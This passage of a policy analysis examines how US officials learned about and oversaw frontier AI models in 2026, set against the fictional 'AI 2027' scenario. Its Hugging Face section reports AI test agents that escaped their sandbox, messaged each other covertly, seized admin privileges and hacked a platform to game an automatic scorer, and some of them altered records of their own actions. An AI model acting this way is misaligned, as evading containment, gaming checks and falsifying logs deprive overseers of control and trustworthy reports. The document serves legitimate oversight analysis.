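They did not answer Sacks's objection. The draft already ruled out licensing on paper, but he expected it to become licensing in practice. Lawyers with no obvious interest in his side saw the same possibility. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned clients that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expectations, and that with classified criteria a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, pointed out that companies that decline could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Less than two weeks after the signing, administration officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, although compliance was optional.

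Senator Bernie Sanders, in contrast, said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". His complaint is more relevant to the lateness claim. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models. That early look covers only models that are good at hacking and that a company plans to release, and the benchmarks don't measure whether a model deceives the people testing it. Under this order, the officials in AI 2027 would have had an early look at Agent-2 only if OpenBrain had planned to release it, and they would have learned nothing about Agent-4's loyalties.

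### Phone calls instead of a committee

The committee claim is partly right, since about a dozen people visibly influenced the outcome and several of them ran companies. But they never met as one body or voted, and they had no list of members, which the working group that critics disliked would have had. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the plans in official meetings, while the people who reportedly changed the president's mind telephoned him. One of those callers had left his White House post two months before.

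The president could overrule everyone else involved, and he did so twice. He first set aside the text that his chief of staff and treasury secretary supported, then signed most of it. Congress was watching but took no part in the decision. A House subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for two days after the signing. Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). He could say so in public, unlike the senators who knew about Stellar Wind.

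One weakness of deciding through personal access is that people leave their jobs. Wiles spent eight months coordinating the departments and agencies that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. She has since left the job, and the White House has had to work out who does it now.

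## Who may use a new model: the closed-door arrangements of summer 2026

The executive order of 2 June 2026 invited labs to let the government test their models before release. Over the rest of the summer, officials also gained a say in who could use a model and how soon. They arranged this with a few labs, mostly in private. The result is closer to the joint committee in *AI 2027* than anything the June order set up.

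### The blacklist and the export controls

The administration had already tried blunter methods. In March the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms unrelated to releasing a model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeals court's opinion, recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the department's terms, which Anthropic refused on the second day.

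Hegseth's threat was much broader than the formal determination that followed. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable, quotes a post in which he barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The determination of 3 March covered only the use of Claude in the department's systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

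The designation rested on two laws: a statute on supply chain risks to the Defense Department (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Anthropic (2026) describes both in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the designation under each law in separate courts, which ruled in opposite ways. A federal judge in California suspended the designation under the first law on 26 March. In August she ruled it illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

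The Washington court upheld the second version on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

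Judges could examine the designation because the department had acted under a statute and given written reasons. The designation also affected only one customer, though a very large one, and Anthropic survived the loss. In late September, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The government then tried export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes these as the government's second improvised attempt to limit access to frontier models on national security grounds. It doesn't give their legal basis or say how they ended, so the controls are much weaker evidence of what officials could lawfully do than the designation is. Such interventions also have a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning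 that if the government can pull leading US models at short notice, customers around the world "will plan around that uncertainty", for example by adopting Chinese systems.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The White House had objected in May to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, but Mythos already had users by then.

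The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials made it more than five weeks before the agencies were due to finish the classified tests that would show which models needed review under the June order.

OpenAI agreed, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), though the order did not require it to. It may have shared the government's worry, since it had favoured the stricter draft that Trump set aside in May. But it also knew that the administration had blacklisted a competitor four months earlier for refusing a demand. These motives could both have played a part, and Altman's message doesn't show which mattered more.

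The preview doesn't seem to have lasted long. Within weeks, Axios reported that the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic had government approval before wide release. The government gained a say over individual customers. Approving each customer goes further than the June order, which provides for the developer and the government to choose early partners together.

This episode counts against the claim that governments are informed late, at least for models intended for commercial release. Officials knew about GPT-5.6 before customers did, early enough to change how OpenAI released it.

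### The partner lists

Anthropic had itself picked the first organisations to use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the two labs' new models. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and names the government programme as Gold Eagle. Both labs' partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

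Two unnamed people are weak evidence for such a large claim, though it fits what Altman had told his staff three weeks earlier. The White House and CNBC's sources could both be right if a lab was free to stay out of the programme but had little say over the list once it joined.

The arrangement is voluntary only for the labs. A bank or power company that wants early access needs the government's approval. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership in the programme was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now" and described outsiders' confusion about how it worked.

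A company left off the list has less time than its competitors to fix its software before attackers get a comparable model. If it doesn't know the criteria, it can't tell whether officials applied them fairly. There is no evidence that officials favoured anyone, but Kokotajlo's argument for openness in Plan A, that outsiders could see whether a regulator was treating companies unequally, also applies to this list.

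### The framework of August

The agencies finished their framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security had to design it in consultation with the White House and other agencies, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (Axios, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). So on paper the intelligence agencies had won the argument with Commerce over who should lead the testing.

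The framework sets the terms for the order's review of models' hacking ability, which lasts up to 30 days. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and rules out restricting them after release.

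On Tuesday 4 August, officials presented the framework to company representatives at a closed meeting in Washington. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details. Officials told the companies that the text would not become public. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials also planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

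Reports conflict on how much the labs contributed to the framework. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that these companies had not yet seen the details. Forlini (2026) described the meeting as a review of the current draft, although the White House had called the framework complete the day before. The labs may have seen an early version and then had to wait for the final one. In that case they had some influence over the framework, but the agencies kept control of the text. If Semafor's sources meant that the labs had seen nothing, the meeting was closer to an announcement than a negotiation.

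### The argument over secrecy

Officials had security reasons for some of the secrecy. The June order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold a model must cross. If these were public, attackers could learn which capabilities the government worries about, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also need confidentiality because they are handing over their most valuable product. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the protections the order requires, including rules on intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure.

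These reasons don't obviously cover the whole document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework. The framework should include how a lab submits a model and who the trusted partners are. Knowing the submission procedure would help a hacker very little. A list of partners might help more, but officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

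The administration's other defence was that participation was voluntary. Critics doubted that this would last. The Center for AI Safety thought the government might enforce the framework as mandatory, given how often it had already tried to restrict access. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Sacks had made much the same prediction to Trump in May, while trying to stop the order.

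Both the left and the right pressed the government to publish the framework. On 3 August, Senate Democrats released a letter asking officials for a detailed and public framework. Two days later the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, announced that it had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. That law lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets, so it matters that the order doesn't classify the framework. In September more than 25 organisations of the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also wrote to the White House. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,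 2026).

Smaller companies and developers of open models complained that officials had left them out of the conversations. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, and the magazine reported that smaller labs worried the rules could entrench the dominant firms. The framework exempted open models, but on 12 August WIRED reported that the White House planned to extend it to them once they reached the frontier. The Center for AI Safety noted that the gap was closing. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Open developers therefore expected to come under rules they had not read, though their larger competitors had.

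Secrecy could also undermine the framework's purpose. A lab that hasn't seen the rules may not opt in, as Semafor's industry sources feared, and officials would then learn about its models no earlier than the public does.

The framework's text was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when Conner's article appeared on 13 October, ten weeks after the closed meeting. Conner listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to allies such as Britain, which OpenBrain keeps uninformed in *AI 2027*.

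The government no longer learned late about models awaiting release, but Congress, smaller companies and the public knew only that reviews existed and could not read the rules. Senators could criticise the secrecy, but without the text they could not judge whether the reviews were strict or fair.

### The accord and the task force

The administration added a second, more public arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Basu reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility"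 for safety.

The signing followed a closed lunch at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Trump posted the agreement on social media, so outsiders could read this one. Some of the executives had influence in Washington apart from any formal role. Greg Brockman, who attended for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president.

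Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* also has ten votes, but Trump did not say who would sit on his board. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (Benbrook, 2026) names its four leaders, all government officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. They were to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have.

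On 3 December the task force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters report, gives the main ones. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board will aim to meet to review its compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, and that the accord doesn't make clear what happens if a company doesn't comply. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the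 meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems fair, because a company that misses a published date will at least have to explain itself.

At the same meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The companies that made the discoveries helped reassure the public about them. The assessment may well be correct, but the public would have more reason to trust it if the government had announced it alone.

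### How close this comes to the Oversight Committee

Authority over frontier models in Washington is now divided among several officials and bodies. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, two White House offices handled the request about GPT-5.6, and the task force's four leaders oversee the accord. The president can overrule all of them. The table compares the two main arrangements with the fictional committee.

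| | Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Officials and the leaders of one company | Federal agencies and the labs that opt in | The president and six companies |
| What it covers | Whether to keep using a model inside the company | The hacking ability of models before release | The companies' own safety controls |
| What it rests on | A government contract | An executive order, with voluntary participation | A pledge |
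| Who can read the terms | Not stated in the story | Officials and the companies they briefed | Anyone |

The framework is the closer match in its small membership and secrecy, and to some extent in how officials and labs prepared it. But its participants don't sit on one body or vote. A lab decides whether to submit a model, and officials examine it. If CNBC's sources were right about the partner lists, officials also made the final decision on early customers. They would then have had more power over that question than officials have in *AI 2027*, where they share the committee with company leaders. The labs kept the decisions that the Oversight Committee was set up to make, such as whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned.

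This arrangement was also harder to challenge than the blacklist. Anthropic could take the designation to court because the department had issued a determination under two statutes. OpenAI complied with a request, so no judge had reason to review it. A company left off the partner list has no published rule to cite, and the June order gives it no rights it could enforce against the government.

### Whether any of it reaches internal use

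The review applies only to models that a lab plans to release, so the framework doesn't cover a model kept in-house, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The closest it comes is allowing a lab to request a ruling on a model still under development.

Axios' sources said that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be in high-security storage with detailed logs. This more likely means the government's employees than the lab's, though only the text could settle it. The order calls for safeguards against insider risk when the government gets access to a company's model, and limiting which officials can open it would be an obvious one. If it means the lab's own employees, the government would be restricting internal use for the first time, though only for a month and only for labs that had volunteered.

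The accord comes closer to covering internal use. The companies promised controls to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, a promise that would be empty if it didn't cover models running inside the labs. But each company writes its own controls and hires the auditor, and its own board reviews the result. The published commitments don't require anyone to tell the government what the auditor finds. When OpenAI paused some internal uses of a model called Astra in August, it was applying its own security standards.

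## The Hugging Face break-in and what labs must report

In July 2026, the month before OpenAI's pause on Astra, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research model that it kept in-house. The research model carried out most of the attack, so the episode shows how soon officials hear about an unreleased model.

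OpenAI seems to have told the White House within about a day of learning that its own agents were responsible. But its staff had seen warning signs since May, and no law in force that summer clearly required the company to report them.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The trouble seems to have begun in May. According to the Center for AI Safety, researchers testing hacking ability mistakenly left out a file that a model needed, and the model tried to ask other models whether they had it. Soon agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages and helping with each other's tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around the end of May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and other agents going online without permission.

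On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July a change the agents had made caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrative privileges. It revoked the privileges, removed the message board and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI says the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

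OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but did not know whose agent it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The agents had also entered OpenAI's own systems, and an alert went off there on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and said so publicly the next day.

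### How late the government was

OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before the public announcement, according to a single anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Nobody has published the date. If the briefing identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers, it must have taken place on 20 or 21 July. A White House official told Reuters that by 23 July Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two White House offices involved in June's request to restrict GPT-5.6.

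So the information lag was at most a day if it starts when OpenAI knew about the break-in, and nearly two months if it starts with the first warning sign. The table below gives the time from each date to 21 July. Its last two columns show when a report would have been due under California's and New York's laws if they had covered each event.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | When | Days until 21 July | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
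|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using a message board and going online without permission | Late May | About 55 | Mid-June | End of May |
| Agents were moving through the company's network | 27 June | 24 | 12 July | 30 June |
| Agents had gained administrative privileges | 4 July | 17 | 19 July | 7 July |
| Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 1 | 4 August | 23 July |

The row for 4 July matters most because a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report the day before the main attack began, while a 15-day deadline would have produced one six days after it ended.

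The authorities heard about the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement when it went public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out its own role four days later. Until then, the authorities had a complaint about an attack by an unidentified AI agent but no way of knowing that it came from a safety test at an American lab.

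Officials had no legal power to stop OpenAI's tests, but in June the White House had persuaded the company to restrict a release just by asking. It could have tried asking again on 5 July if it had known about the outage. Officials had just begun approving GPT-5.6's customers one at a time when the 27 June alert went off, so they were vetting the model's users while OpenAI was misjudging what agents were doing inside the company.

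In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders understand the evidence against their model and hesitate. But OpenAI's staff apparently underestimated what they saw, and a company can't brief officials on a danger it hasn't recognised.

### The account arrives in pieces

The public learned what had happened in stages. On 21 July OpenAI described agents that had gone looking for the answers to a test. Its researchers did not reveal the messages dating back to May or the outage of 4 July until 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. In a 37-page report on 26 August, OpenAI disclosed the alert of 27 June and the decision to carry on, and conceded that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

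On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the account of the motive, finding that the agents already had a way to produce answers and had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wanted to make their answers look honestly earned, and some had altered the records of their own actions.

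OpenAI requested this analysis and set its limits. The analysis covered 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Neither period includes May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. They did get about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about what the managers did.

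In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, according to Mission Local. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Former officials had warned of that possibility in August.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. A badly configured test environment had let the models onto the internet. Meta then reported similar incidents. A duty to report would not have revealed Anthropic's cases any earlier, because the company didn't know about them until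 it did this review.

### Astra and who decided

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might be the first model to have "critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. It paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards and postponed its release. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

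OpenAI made these decisions alone, with no equivalent of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. Government officials had no vote and, as far as anyone has reported, did not help write the new standards. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been in Washington in late July to press for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model.

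Some observers thought the pause was also good publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays the view of Business Insider's Pranav Dixit that OpenAI could call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. But a delayed release costs a lab revenue, and OpenAI's account of its own mistakes was unflattering.

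### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress reacted within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would also let US officials order a shutdown when a model put human life or the economy at risk. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the limits of its safeguards and the security of its test environments.

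House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. But they are in the minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

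Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, to open a Senate investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Congress turns to subpoenas at once in *AI 2027*, but the real Congress mostly sent letters, which a company may answer as fully as it likes. Mission Local wrote in September that demands for key records had been "to little avail".

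State officials moved more forcefully. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena and California's announced an investigation. Congress has wider powers than a state attorney general, but a state attorney general can issue a subpoena without the Speaker's permission.

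### What each reporting duty would have caught

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government. They had to describe training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the security around them and the results of safety tests. Trump repealed the order in January 2025. If it had still been in force, and OpenAI's research model had been over the threshold, federal officials would probably have known that the model existed and how well it could hack. They would not necessarily have known that it had escaped, because the order covered training and tests rather than accidents.

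California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and uses the same computing threshold. It covers accidents, but only certain kinds. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the law's definition of "critical safety incident" soon after the break-in. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

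When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The METR and Redwood analysis has since shown that they had. The condition that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it is arguably met too, because this test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding tests like this one. The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

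California officials did not think the law applied. On 10 August, 16 days before the analysis came out, Jonathan Snow told the Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow is a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. His office has not changed its view, and told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing left out the deception category.

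SB 53 also has a rule on internal use, which might have mattered more. According to Cal OES's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a large developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The rule doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this, without minimum requirements, rewards companies for assessing less. A quarterly summary at the end of June could have mentioned the message board, but only if somebody at OpenAI had judged it a catastrophic risk. The people on call that week had just decided that it wasn't a reason to stop the test.

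Breaking the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

| Rule | In force in July 2026 | Who gets the information | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No, repealed January 2025 | Federal government | The research model's existence and test results |
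| California's SB 53 | Yes | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, in the state's view |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 2027 | State government | Probably nothing, since it defines incidents as California does |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, starts January 2027 | State government | Possibly weak monitoring, through audits from 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but neither applies to an incident that falls outside the legal definition. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers. An auditor doesn't have to wait for the company to recognise an incident, and could have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was not alerting the researchers who ran the tests. But with only one audit a year, it would have taken luck to catch the problem between May and July.

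In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

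OpenAI's proposal would cover only conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously the outage of 4 July, when the agents had taken over OpenAI's own systems and a warning would have been most useful.

### From Sacramento to the White House

Even a complete report to California might never have reached a federal official. Under SB 53, the state attorney general or the emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither has to. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the law's text on CounselStack. The report can also contain very little. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists its contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved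 a frontier model.

Summaries about internal use may be shared even less widely than incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of this information, since it is the most likely to bear on national security and state agencies often lack the expertise to act on it. The public has even less access. CalMatters (2025) explained that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that legislators and the governor may see redacted versions. From 2027 the emergency office will publish its own report on the incidents it is told about.

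In July, the White House knew about the break-in only from OpenAI's voluntary briefing and the news. The state laws played no part, and there is no sign that the administration wanted to rely on them, since it has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

### How outsiders found out more in the autumn

In October, METR published a review, based on access OpenAI had given it, that found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents.

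The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information from the labs that most members of Congress could only request. It confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that it was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of Trump's AI task force, so its findings could easily reach the White House. But its inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, which makes it poorly suited to investigating a model that no consumer can use.

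Mills's Axios article of 24 November, which drew on insiders, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the labs did that, officials would depend even more on briefings and leaks.

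### Knowing before having to act

Several proposals would have the government build up its knowledge now, before it knows whether it will need to intervene. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that it should do this for automated AI research, which drives the progress multiplier in *AI 2027*. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028. Evidence conflicts on whether automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models set a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speedup as of August 2026. Officials are poorly placed to judge between these findings, and the institute thinks they need more than open letters and companies' private studies.

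The institute's plan is to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous enough to justify a change of course, and to find out whether the labs are getting close to them. Congress would require labs to disclose how they manage these risks and to report incidents, and it would require protection for whistleblowers. The testing centre CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly. The institute looked for measures that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if the feared acceleration never came. It also argues that an unprepared government would be more likely to overreact after a shock, for example by banning datacentres.

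Arnold and Llerena would change the reporting laws to require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public thinks about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under SB 53, a company has to report only after it establishes that an incident involved deception and a greater risk of catastrophe, even though the purpose of a report is to help people find that out. The outage of 4 July would probably have qualified under Arnold and Llerena's standard.

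One objection is that reporting burdens labs, particularly when a lab is still trying to regain control of its models. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over, with routine information sent in periodic reports. They add that most of the burden comes from producing the information, so sharing it more widely adds little work. The objection is stronger for small developers, but SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

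Secrecy is a harder problem, because a useful report on the break-in would describe weaknesses that other hackers could exploit and details of an unreleased model that competitors would like to have. SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but then nobody outside the government can check whether labs are filing them or officials are reading them. Arnold and Llerena accept confidentiality for trade secrets but want as much public discussion as possible. They point out that employees of rival labs, academics and online sceptics asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face incident.

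Voluntary disclosure also puts candid labs at a disadvantage. OpenAI published its mistakes and got a subpoena and a Senate investigation, while a lab that had kept quiet about a similar incident would have faced neither. A legal duty to report would remove some of that disadvantage, if someone could detect labs that broke it.

The labs also have reason to be wary of how officials might use what they learn. The administration that would receive the reports blacklisted Anthropic. The Institute for Progress says new measures should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Reporting only to the executive branch would inform the government sooner, but it would also give a few officials more power over the labs without telling Congress or the courts anything. Arnold and Llerena want legislatures and close allies to receive information as well. They note that the European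 Union's AI Office will soon receive reports of this kind under the AI Act and could share them with Washington under a confidentiality agreement, so American officials may learn about some American labs from Brussels.

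## Whether a joint committee could lawfully decide, and what would check it

Officials who learn of a dangerous model in time still need a lawful way to act. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates the Oversight Committee by amending the Defense Department's contract with OpenBrain. No American statute provides for a body like this. Whether it would be lawful depends mostly on what it decides, because a company may let outsiders vote on its own affairs, but the Constitution limits how far company executives can vote on government decisions.

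### What a contract could bind

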